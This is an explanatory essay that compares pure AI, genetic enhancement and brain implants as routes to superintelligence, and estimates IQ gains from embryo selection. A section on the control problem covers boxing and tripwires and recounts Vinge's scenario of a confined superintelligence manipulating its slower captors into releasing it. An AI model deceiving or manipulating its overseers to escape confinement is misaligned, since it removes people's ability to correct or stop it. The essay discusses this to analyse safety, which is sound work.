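# Human augmentation or pure AI: comparing the routes to superintelligence and how each could be controlled

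## The routes to superintelligence and the problem of control

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped most later discussion of the subject. A computer program, a sufficiently altered human being or a very well-organized group could all qualify. Excelling at one task is not enough, so the definition excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment.

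People who hope for or fear superintelligence have mostly had one of two projects in mind. Pure AI is machine intelligence built from scratch, neither copied from a particular brain nor joined to one. Augmentation raises the abilities of existing or future people through genetics, implants, drugs or close coupling to machines. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it begins with a scan of a person's brain and ends with software. The difference between pure AI and augmentation matters for safety because an AI has only the goals that its training or programming gives it, while an enhanced person starts out with human goals, which may be good or bad.

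### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's 2014 guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes the three ways he distinguishes in which a mind could be "super". A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A simulated researcher running at 10,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as a scientific community many times larger and better organized than today's. It does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take, much as humans can do things that no other animal can.

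The last of these is the hardest to picture. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" If the answer is no, speed alone does not improve the quality of a mind's thinking.

Bostrom nevertheless thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, because a fast mind or a large enough team could work on designing a better mind. A route that leads to only one form, or stops well short of superintelligence, can therefore still matter because of what its products later build.

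People disagree about how much a collective gains from extra members. One participant in the reading group had counted significant scientific advances and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. By that count, the extra scientists added almost nothing, and the participant blamed the way science organizes and spreads its results. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. An informal count like this cannot show which explanation is right. But if poor organization limits progress, a large population of cleverer people (or of AI copies) would achieve less than we would expect from its size.

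### Five routes

Bostrom's book describes five routes, two of which end in software.

Artificial intelligence, the first route, means writing or training a program that thinks, without copying anyone's brain. In an essay for The Conversation that followed the book, Bostrom described versions that work from mathematical first principles, versions that rely on brute computing power, and "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some principles from the brain.

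In whole brain emulation, researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and a powerful computer would run the resulting map along with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom expected this to require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

The biological route improves the brain itself, modestly through better nutrition and perhaps much more through genetics. *SRG 4*, the reading group's guide to this part of the book, highlights iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into a single human generation, and genetic "spell-checking", which would remove the mutations that every human genome carries.

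Brain-computer interfaces would connect a brain directly to a machine, for instance through an implant that gives perfect recall or fast arithmetic. Bostrom doubted that they would lead to superintelligence, because implants carry serious health risks, it is hard to improve on eyes, ears and hands as channels for information, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

A network or organization might become superintelligent through better communication, better-aligned incentives and better ways of pooling what its members know, even if each member has only ordinary intelligence. Bostrom treats the internet as one candidate.

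These routes can overlap. One reader of *SRG 4* argued that a team of humans with steadily improving AI tools has no upper limit to its intelligence, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Such a team is a hybrid system, in which people and AI produce results by thinking together. Bostrom doesn't list hybrid systems as a separate route.

### The control problem

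Whoever creates a superintelligence faces the control problem, which is how to make sure it acts in their interests. This is difficult because the creators are less capable than the system they are supervising. People normally manage a powerful new technology by watching it, correcting mistakes and switching it off if necessary, but all of these methods become less dependable when the system can anticipate them.

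Bostrom divides methods of controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, regardless of its goals. Its methods are boxing (confining the system), incentives (giving it reasons to cooperate), stunting (limiting its abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it does not choose to do harm. Its methods are direct specification (spelling out rules or goals), domesticity (giving it modest ambitions), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation.

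Augmentation counts as a method of control because one way to get a superintelligence with decent motives is to start with a mind that already has them and make it smarter. This is a large part of the appeal of enhancing people, but it assumes that the motives survive the enhancement.

Vinge had little faith in capability control. In the 1993 essay he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favor the rivals. This second argument rests mainly on competition between people, so it applies to any safeguard that reduces performance.

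### Two traditions

The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that such a machine would probably be built within the twentieth century and that humanity's survival depended on building it early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition raises the control problem, though Good did not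 pursue it.

A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion applied Good's argument to people by replacing "machine" with "person". Improving people is also an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could help to produce even better people. The logic still holds, but the practical obstacles are greater than for machines. Another participant pointed out that a person of unheard-of general intelligence would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field at once. And if the improvement is genetic, each round has to wait for children to grow up.

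The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in 1956. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed this idea into a research program with his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He aimed to help people understand complicated situations faster and better, and solve problems that had seemed insoluble. His laboratory built a computer system to do this and was using it daily by the mid-1960s. The staff used their own tools to develop the next ones. This was also a loop in which each improvement helped produce the next, but a person took part in every round.

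Vinge brought the two traditions together in a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. It lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge called the networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification" and judged them a much easier route than pure AI, arguing that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in 2008. Vinge suggested modest projects, such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, but made a bold forecast that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

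### Bostrom's verdict

Two decades later, Bostrom thought that several routes lead to superintelligence and that most of them end in machines. Having several routes is supposed to make arrival more likely, since if one is blocked, the others remain open. A reader of *SRG 4* objected that the routes are not independent. The objection has some force, because emulation, interfaces and AI all depend on progress in computing, so a single obstacle there could slow all three.

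The case for machines as the eventual form of superintelligence is stronger because it rests on physical differences. *Superintelligence 5* reports that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Computers are also not limited by the size of a skull, their software can be edited and copied at will, and some kinds of AI could share memories. Enhanced people have none of these advantages, and Bostrom thinks they would hasten machine superintelligence by making faster progress in computer science.

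Bostrom still called enhancing humans first perhaps the most attractive path, because a more competent generation would handle the transition to superintelligence better, not because enhanced people could keep up with machines. Bostrom thought this benefit was worth having even if the transition came somewhat sooner. The route may therefore determine how much control people keep, even where different routes lead to the same kind of superintelligence.

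The same concern led Bostrom to prefer a mathematical approach to AI over neuromorphic AI or brute computing power. The mathematical approach would force programmers to understand what they were building, whereas the other two could succeed without that understanding. Today's leading systems are closer to the kinds he liked less. They are large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computing power, and their developers understand only part of what the training produces.

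### The pace of AI in late 2026

When Bostrom wrote, leading AI researchers surveyed gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Recent measurements suggest a much faster pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original plot. For the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer and found some abilities still growing exponentially. Models do less well on work that requires judgment. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff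 found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check whether progress sped up more easily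 than they can check by how much.

Good's explosion requires more than a doubling of pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which in turn yields more capable models. For an explosion, this loop must keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of computing power. Davidson takes the METR findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about that bottleneck, though a shortage could still slow research later. METR itself saw no bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that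 Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### What a comparison has to settle

With AI moving at this speed, a funder or government cannot choose among the routes on their attractions alone. Five questions decide most of the matter:

- How high is the ceiling? A technique that makes people somewhat cleverer and one that could produce a superintelligence call for different hopes and different precautions.
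- How long is the lead time? For genetic methods the clock runs until the children are adults and doing research, and by then AI may have settled the question.
- Where do the values come from? Developers have to put them into an AI, while an emulation or an enhanced person inherits them from a human being, perhaps with distortions.
- What limits can anyone set? An operator can pause, copy or inspect a program, and most of what goes under the name of boxing would be imprisonment if the subject were a person.
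- What does progress on one route do to the others? Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where pursuing one technology predictably brings on another, and expected work on brain emulation to spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

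## Estimating what genetic enhancement could deliver, and when

Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. Its expected gain is simple to calculate, so sellers' claims can be checked. Selecting once from a normal number of embryos raises expected IQ by a few points. Repeated selection and large-scale editing might raise it much more, but they depend on cell biology techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans.

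### How embryo selection works

In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces more embryos than a couple needs. Doctors give the woman hormones so that many eggs ripen at once, then collect the eggs and fertilize them in a laboratory. After about five days, an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose which embryo the clinic transfers to the uterus first.

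Genetic tests work best for diseases with a single cause. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anemia, which is caused by a specific mutation in one gene. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, so companies predict it with a polygenic score, which adds up many small effects. To build one, researchers collect DNA and test results from a very large number of people and use regression to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower results. These estimates become the variants' weights. To score an embryo, a company multiplies the number of copies it carries of each variant (none, one or two) by that variant's weight, then adds up the results. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, an essay on the genetics site The Infinitesimal, notes that very little of this is AI, despite what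 the marketing suggests.

### The gain from choosing once

Suppose parents pick the highest-scoring of n embryos instead of one at random. The expected gain is:

gain in IQ points = E(n) × 7.5 × r

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The 7.5 is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the genetic differences between siblings. The last term, r, is the predictor's accuracy among siblings, meaning the correlation between embryos' scores and their true genetic values for IQ.

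The 7.5 comes from halving the variance in IQ twice. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. About half of that variance is additive, meaning it comes from genetic effects that sum. Half of the additive variance is between families and half is between siblings, because each child gets a different random half of each parent's genes. The additive variance between siblings is therefore about a quarter of 225, or 56.25, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

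In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples to estimate the gain from a perfect predictor. Bostrom reprinted the results in *Superintelligence*. Setting r to 1 in the formula gives the same results.

| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
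| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

With ten embryos and an accuracy of 0.4, for instance, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 0.4, or about 4.6 points. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain, because the best of a larger batch lies only slightly further out on the bell curve. Ten healthy embryos is already optimistic for one couple. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to produce a pregnancy, and the parents then have to use a lower-ranked one.

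Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. They expected much larger effects from combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which would remove the limit on the number of embryos and allow selection over several generations.

### How accurate the predictors are

A polygenic score for educational attainment partly reflects upbringing, because parents who pass on variants associated with long schooling also tend to provide a home that favors it. Embryos from one couple would share the same home, so only the score's accuracy among siblings matters for choosing among them. Emily Merchant, in an article from UC Davis, says that the latest such score explained about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

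Studies usually report the share of variance in test results that a score explains, rather than r itself. Under the assumptions above, r = √(share / 0.5), so a score whose direct genetic effects explain 8% of the variance has an r of 0.4. For ten embryos, the formula then simplifies to 16.3 times the square root of the share.

Early estimates of the gain from embryo selection were low. Karavani and colleagues ran simulations on real genetic data in 2019 and found that the best of ten embryos would beat the average one by about 2.5 IQ points. Williams, in *Selecting Embryos for IQ, Height Not Currently Practical*, reported their conclusion that selection would bring little benefit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, another essay on The Infinitesimal, used a score that explained 4.9% of the variance and estimated a gain of about 3.5 points. It also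 estimated that even an ideal score built from common variants would gain only 6 points, because a large study of siblings had found that these variants explain about 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, had earlier put the ceiling at 9 points in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), using estimates from the general population that common variants explain at least 33%.

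The best published result since then comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. A one-standard-deviation difference in the score was associated with a 0.355 standard deviation difference in test results within families, compared with 0.406 in the wider sample, so most of the score's predictive power held between siblings. The within-family figure means the score explains about 13% of the variance (0.355 squared), which corresponds to a gain of 5.8 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos.

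The paper argues that even this is too low. The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results. This noise weakens every correlation with the test but doesn't affect how able a child turns out to be. Correcting for it, and combining the British siblings with 736 American pairs, raises the figure to 0.448, which corresponds to about 20% of the variance and a gain of 7.3 points.

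The correction is sound in principle, but it also casts doubt on the 14% ceiling. If the tests behind that ceiling were about as noisy as the UK Biobank's, the real limit for common variants is nearer 23%. The new score would then already capture most of the variance that common variants can explain, and further progress would have to come from rare ones. The paper cites whole-genome work suggesting that common and rare variants together explain 33–40% of the variance. With a score that captured the full 40%, selecting from ten embryos would gain about 10 points.

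The new figures are tentative. The score belongs to a commercial product, and its developers withheld the weights and the full method. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, and the journal's editors acknowledged that outsiders can't independently verify the variance figures. The paper also notes that Lin and colleagues found a larger drop within families in another dataset in 2025. The score's effect is also smaller outside the population it came from, about 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans and about 59% as large in East Asian Americans. At those rates, a 7.3-point gain shrinks to between 4 and 5 points.

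### The 14-point claim

In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics said its newest model could find a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos. The price is about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026).

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's technical paper gives 14.3 points as the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison overstates the benefit of selection because a clinic without the scores would not deliberately choose the lowest-scoring embryo. *Science fictions* had already objected that this comparison "has no correspondence to a real world action". The company's own estimate of the gain from choosing the best embryo over an average one is about 7.2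 points. With five embryos, the difference between highest and lowest falls to 10.8 points, and the gain over an average embryo falls to 5.4.

Komando mentions an unnamed outside analysis that put the real advantage closer to 5 points. The formula gives roughly that for ten embryos if the score explains 10% of the variance instead of the 19% that Nucleus found, or for five embryos if the 19% is right.

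| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain from ten embryos (formula) | Gain as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science fictions*, score then in use | 4.9% | 3.6 | about 3.5 |
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction*, uncorrected | 13% | 5.8 | none given |
| *Science fictions*, ceiling | 14% | 6.1 | 6 |
| Radar Digital, on Nucleus's model | 19% | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction*, corrected | 20% | 7.3 | none given |
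| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling | 33% | 9.4 | 9 |

The sellers and their critics mostly agree on the method but disagree about one input. Even the highest estimate is in single digits. For comparison, *SRG 4* reports that measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and a participant there put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3–4 points.

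An expected gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the company's evidence didn't show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered disease risk, height and eye color, and that Nucleus will appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics shouldn't offer polygenic screening yet. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so nobody will be able to compare its predictions with adult test results until the 2040s.

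### Many rounds of selection

Iterated embryo selection gets around the slow growth of E(n) by repeating selection over several generations. Technicians would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next batch. Each round might take months, and only the last would produce a child.

Ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would use far fewer embryos than a single choice among a thousand and gain far more. Bostrom's table gives an upper limit of 65 IQ points for five such rounds and 130 for ten. These are limits because each round uses up some of the genetic variation available to the next. They also assume a perfect predictor. The corrected 2026 result implies an r of about 0.6, which lowers the limits to roughly 40 and 80 points.

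The real gains would probably be lower still. Most of the variants in a polygenic score are markers, which don't affect the brain but usually sit near a variant that does. Every time eggs and sperm form, the parents' chromosomes swap segments, which separates some markers from the causal variants. A score that works well in the first round will therefore work less well in the tenth, unless researchers find the causal variants.

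Scientists have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but had not done it in humans as of 2025, so nobody can yet try iterated selection on human cells.

### Large-scale editing

Multiplex editing would change many places in a genome at once, rather than waiting for good combinations to turn up. *How to Make Superbabies*, a technical roadmap on the forum LessWrong, argues for doing this on a large scale, for traits ranging from diabetes risk to intelligence. Editing tools already work well in the laboratory, which gives this method a head start over iterated selection. If an average edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a 30-point gain would take 150 successful edits.

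Editing requires more precise genetic prediction than selection does. Selection moves whole stretches of chromosome, so it doesn't matter much whether the marker or its neighbor affects the trait. Editing a marker achieves nothing if the causal variant stays the same. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) adds a safety concern. Neighboring DNA letters may have evolved together, and an edit can create a combination that no living person carries. Benson-Tilsen has heard that this may not be a serious problem but had not looked into it.

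Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle for all the strong methods, meaning those that could add 30 points or more, is epigenetics, not the scores or the editing. A skin cell and an egg carry almost the same DNA, but chemical marks on and around it determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire the right marks during a long development in the ovary or testis, and some marks differ according to which parent a chromosome came from. A stem cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks even if its genome is excellent, and an embryo made from it could die or develop abnormally. Long culture also lets mutations build up, including some associated with cancer, so technicians would have to keep sequencing cells and discarding the damaged ones.

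Some methods might avoid the epigenetic problem. One is to assemble the best individual chromosomes from several cells, possibly without disturbing their epigenetic marks. But nobody knows how to move intact human chromosomes reliably, because they are too small for existing tools, sorting machines would probably break them, and the DNA in sperm is packed very tightly. Another method is to edit the stem cells that produce sperm and return them to the testes, but the unedited cells there would probably outcompete the edited ones.

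Benson-Tilsen still considers several routes plausible within two decades, for much less than the cost of a Manhattan Project, but admits to not being a biologist and warns of a "layman's optimism" that fades when someone tries a specific plan on specific cells. The article proposes a primate research center to check that the methods produce healthy offspring. This precaution is sensible but would add years, since primates also take time to grow up. The law is another obstacle, and the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 went to prison.

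### Beyond the human range

*SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom as saying that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. That conclusion follows from adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, but the effects can't keep adding up indefinitely. If 10,000 variants had equal effects and each were present on half of all chromosomes, someone with the better version at every position would score about 1,500 IQ points above average, which is absurd. IQ also stops meaning much at far lower scores, because tests rank people against one another and a score of 200 would already be rarer than one person in 70 billion.

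It is harder to say how far the sum of gene effects stays accurate. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant objected that a gene's effect depends on which others are present. Another replied that additive effects account for most of the heritability, so interactions matter little for prediction. The reply is right about ordinary people, since a straight line can closely fit a gentle curve over a short range. It is weaker evidence about genomes far outside the ordinary human range, where researchers have nobody to test.

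Farm animals give some reason for optimism about additivity. Breeders have produced broiler chickens several times heavier than those of the 1950s, well outside the original range. But many of these birds have leg and heart problems. *Science fictions* also points out that breeders control the animals' environment and can choose a few sires from a huge population.

Side effects on other traits grow with the size of the change. *Science fictions* lists genetic correlations between IQ and other traits, including +0.21 with autism, –0.25 with conscientiousness and –0.10 with agreeableness. A 7-point gain is about two-thirds of a genetic standard deviation for IQ, so at a correlation of –0.25 it would lower the genetic component of conscientiousness by about 0.17 of a standard deviation, which few parents would notice. A 100-point gain would lower it by about 2.4 standard deviations if the correlation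 held. Agreeableness would also fall, which could affect whether enhanced people would be benevolent. Some side effects matter even after one round of selection. The essay estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4 times.

The 2026 sibling paper is more reassuring. It checked 20 psychological traits in American children and found that a higher cognitive score went with fewer attention problems, fewer psychotic-like symptoms and, weakly, fewer autistic traits. But those comparisons were between unrelated children aged nine and ten, which is too young for most bipolar disorder to appear. Parents could also select on several traits at once, accepting a smaller IQ gain in exchange for protection on the others, though this works only for side effects that someone has measured.

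### Algernon's law

A more general objection is that natural selection would probably have already found any simple change that could make people much smarter without serious drawbacks. People call this Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes a mouse and then a man brilliant.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that any single gene or drug could add 30 IQ points. It is weaker where conditions have changed since our ancestors' time. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a disadvantage when food was scarce but matters little now. Large heads made birth dangerous before surgeons could deliver babies safely. Evolution also favored variants that left more surviving descendants, so one that helped people do mathematics but slightly reduced their fertility would have been selected against.

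The law also doesn't rule out gains from combining many tiny improvements. When a variant changes IQ by a fraction of a point, natural selection acts on it so weakly that good and bad versions can coexist for thousands of generations. Rare harmful mutations are an even clearer case, because new ones arise in every child even as selection removes old ones. Genetic "spell-checking" would correct the mutations that remain, so it is probably the route to a large gain that the law gives the least reason to doubt. The law applies somewhat more to extreme changes. A genome with thousands of favorable variants together has never existed, so evolution provides no evidence about its drawbacks.

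### Who would use it

The effect on society depends on how many parents take part. Bostrom considered three levels of adoption:

- If about 0.25% of children came from selection among two to ten embryos, the social effect would be negligible, and the controversy would matter more than the children's abilities.
- At 10%, choosing one embryo in ten would put many enhanced students in elite universities.
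- At over 90%, choosing one in a hundred would make the IQs typical of eminent scientists at least ten times as common.

Iterated selection changes the picture, because even at 0.25% its children could dominate the top of science and the professions.

Today's methods are in the first of these situations. About 2% of American babies come from IVF. If each of them gained 7 points, the number of people in their generation with IQs above 145 would rise by only about 6%, whereas it would roughly quadruple if every American baby gained 7 points.

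Demand may be higher than earlier surveys suggested. *Iterated embryo selection*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of screening embryos for intelligence. It also cites Shulman and Bostrom's observation that approval of IVF was similarly low until the first IVF baby was born in 1978. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But choosing in a survey is much easier than going through IVF, and price matters too. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

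### How long it would take

Bostrom added up three delays: 5–10 years to gather enough data for effective selection, another 10 to reach a significant number of parents, and a further 20–25 for the children to grow up and become productive. The total is 35–45 years, or roughly 2049 to 2059 counting from 2014.

The data became available roughly on schedule, but embryo selection is not yet in wide use. If wide use takes another ten years, the first large group of selected children will begin their careers between about 2056 and 2061, with an advantage of a few IQ points.

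Strong enhancement would take longer. It needs eggs and sperm grown from human stem cells, a solution to the epigenetic problem and much better genetic data. Doing it for millions of children would probably also require artificial wombs. Most of these don't yet exist for humans, and medical regulators move slowly, so 15–30 years of development is a reasonable guess. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, which puts the first large cohort of strongly enhanced adults between about 2061 and 2076. Those adults would need more time to solve the problems people hoped they would solve.

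A small pilot group could arrive sooner, and AI, which is advancing on a scale of months, might speed up the laboratory work considerably. But the children would still take almost as long to grow up. If a clinic transferred a strongly enhanced embryo tomorrow, the child would be 15 in 2042, and even a prodigy would have little time to contribute to research before then.

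## Judging whether brain implants could make people superintelligent

Surgeons can implant a brain-computer interface in an adult, so this route avoids the wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up. The interface picks up signals from neurons, stimulates neurons, or does both, while software translates between the brain and a machine. If such a link could make people much smarter, the gain might come within months of the operation.

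Bostrom doubted the case for implants because of their health risks and the brain's own bottlenecks. He also argued that improving a healthy brain is harder than repairing a damaged one, and that an implant that removed the bottlenecks would itself be a general AI, which would not need to be inside a person's head.

### Surgery, repair and enhancement

Electrodes can cause infection or bleeding, drift out of place, or impair thinking. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, color naming and verbal memory. People with severe disabilities may reasonably accept such risks, but healthy volunteers would want a large gain in return. A researcher in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* names surgery and its complications as the main current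 danger.

This objection will probably weaken with time. Most of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of the brain within weeks of the January 2024 operation, but new software restored the lost performance. Synchron, another maker, avoids opening the skull by passing its electrodes through a blood vessel, though they pick up a weaker signal. Even if surgery becomes safer, it would still be unclear whether an implant can do anything useful for a healthy brain.

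Engineers know what a brain implant has to do to repair a lost function. For example, a paralyzed person's brain still produces commands for movement, so the implant only has to read them and carry them past the injury. Nobody knows in comparable detail what an implant would have to do to make someone smarter.

The best counterexample is a memory implant that Bostrom discusses. Berger and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press one of two levers, wait, and then press the other. Electrodes recorded activity in one part of the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, and a model predicted the pattern that should follow in the next part. When a drug disrupted the normal process, stimulating the second part with the predicted pattern restored performance. An especially clear version of the pattern made undrugged rats perform better than normal. Bostrom pointed out that the device only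 had to tell two memories apart, and asked whether it would have helped rats that could use pen and paper.

Hampson and colleagues tested the method in humans in 2018, with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They modeled each patient's own brain activity during successful memorizing. Playing that pattern back while patients studied pictures improved short-term recall by 37% over baseline and recall after a longer delay by 35%. A 2024 follow-up with 14 patients instead used a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in only about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and roughly a third of those changes were for the worse. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, performance changed in about 38% of combinations, with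 more than four improvements for every decline.

So the people with the greatest impairments benefited most clearly, as we would expect from Bostrom's distinction. The trials also tested memory for pictures, which is much narrower than general intelligence, and every participant had epilepsy.

### What people can do with implants

Speech implants are the field's greatest success. They record from the brain areas that control the mouth and throat while a paralyzed person tries to speak, and software turns the activity into text or a synthetic voice. In 2023, Willett and colleagues reached 62 words per minute and Metzger and colleagues reached 78, but both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) got 97.5% of words right at about 32 words per minute for a man with the degenerative disease ALS. He later used the system at home for thousands of hours, at about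 56 words per minute. For typing, Jude and colleagues (2025) decoded attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard at up to 22 words per minute.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken presentation | 160 | 13 | |
| Expert typing by hand | 120 | 10 | |
| Speech implant, Metzger and colleagues | 78 | 6.5 | about 25% |
| Speech implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 | 5.2 | about 24% |
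| Speech implant, Card and colleagues | 32 | 2.7 | 2.5% |
| Typing implant, Jude and colleagues | 22 | 1.8 | 1.6% |

The bit rates assume five characters per word and one bit per character, and ignore errors. Producing 32 accurate words a minute is an enormous improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, and the company reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. People with paralysis have used it to move a cursor, play video games, design objects on a computer and control a robotic arm. Its first patient reached 8 bits per second on a test of clicking squares in a grid, which was well above the earlier record for an implant but slower than a skilled mouse user. Elon Musk's stated purpose for the company is more ambitious. He said in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that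 a fast enough interface would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has a name that reflects a similar ambition. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and a plan to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without placing electrodes in brain tissue. It had a research program then, but no results in people. Paradromics, which also makes high-capacity implants, tested its device in a person for about 20 minutes during epilepsy surgery in 2025 and then won permission for a speech trial.

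All these demonstrations replace a lost ability, and none made a healthy person smarter. The companies that talk of merging people with AI also give few details. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav writes that nobody seems to have published a clear account of how a merger would work, and that most proposals amount to faster interaction with a separate AI. Musk has described a "tertiary layer" of the mind that would feel like part of oneself, but that feeling wouldn't show whether the person or the AI was doing the thinking.

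### Would more bandwidth help?

Bostrom observed that the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the cortex specializes in interpreting them. Extra data would therefore do little for thinking unless the brain also became better at interpreting it.

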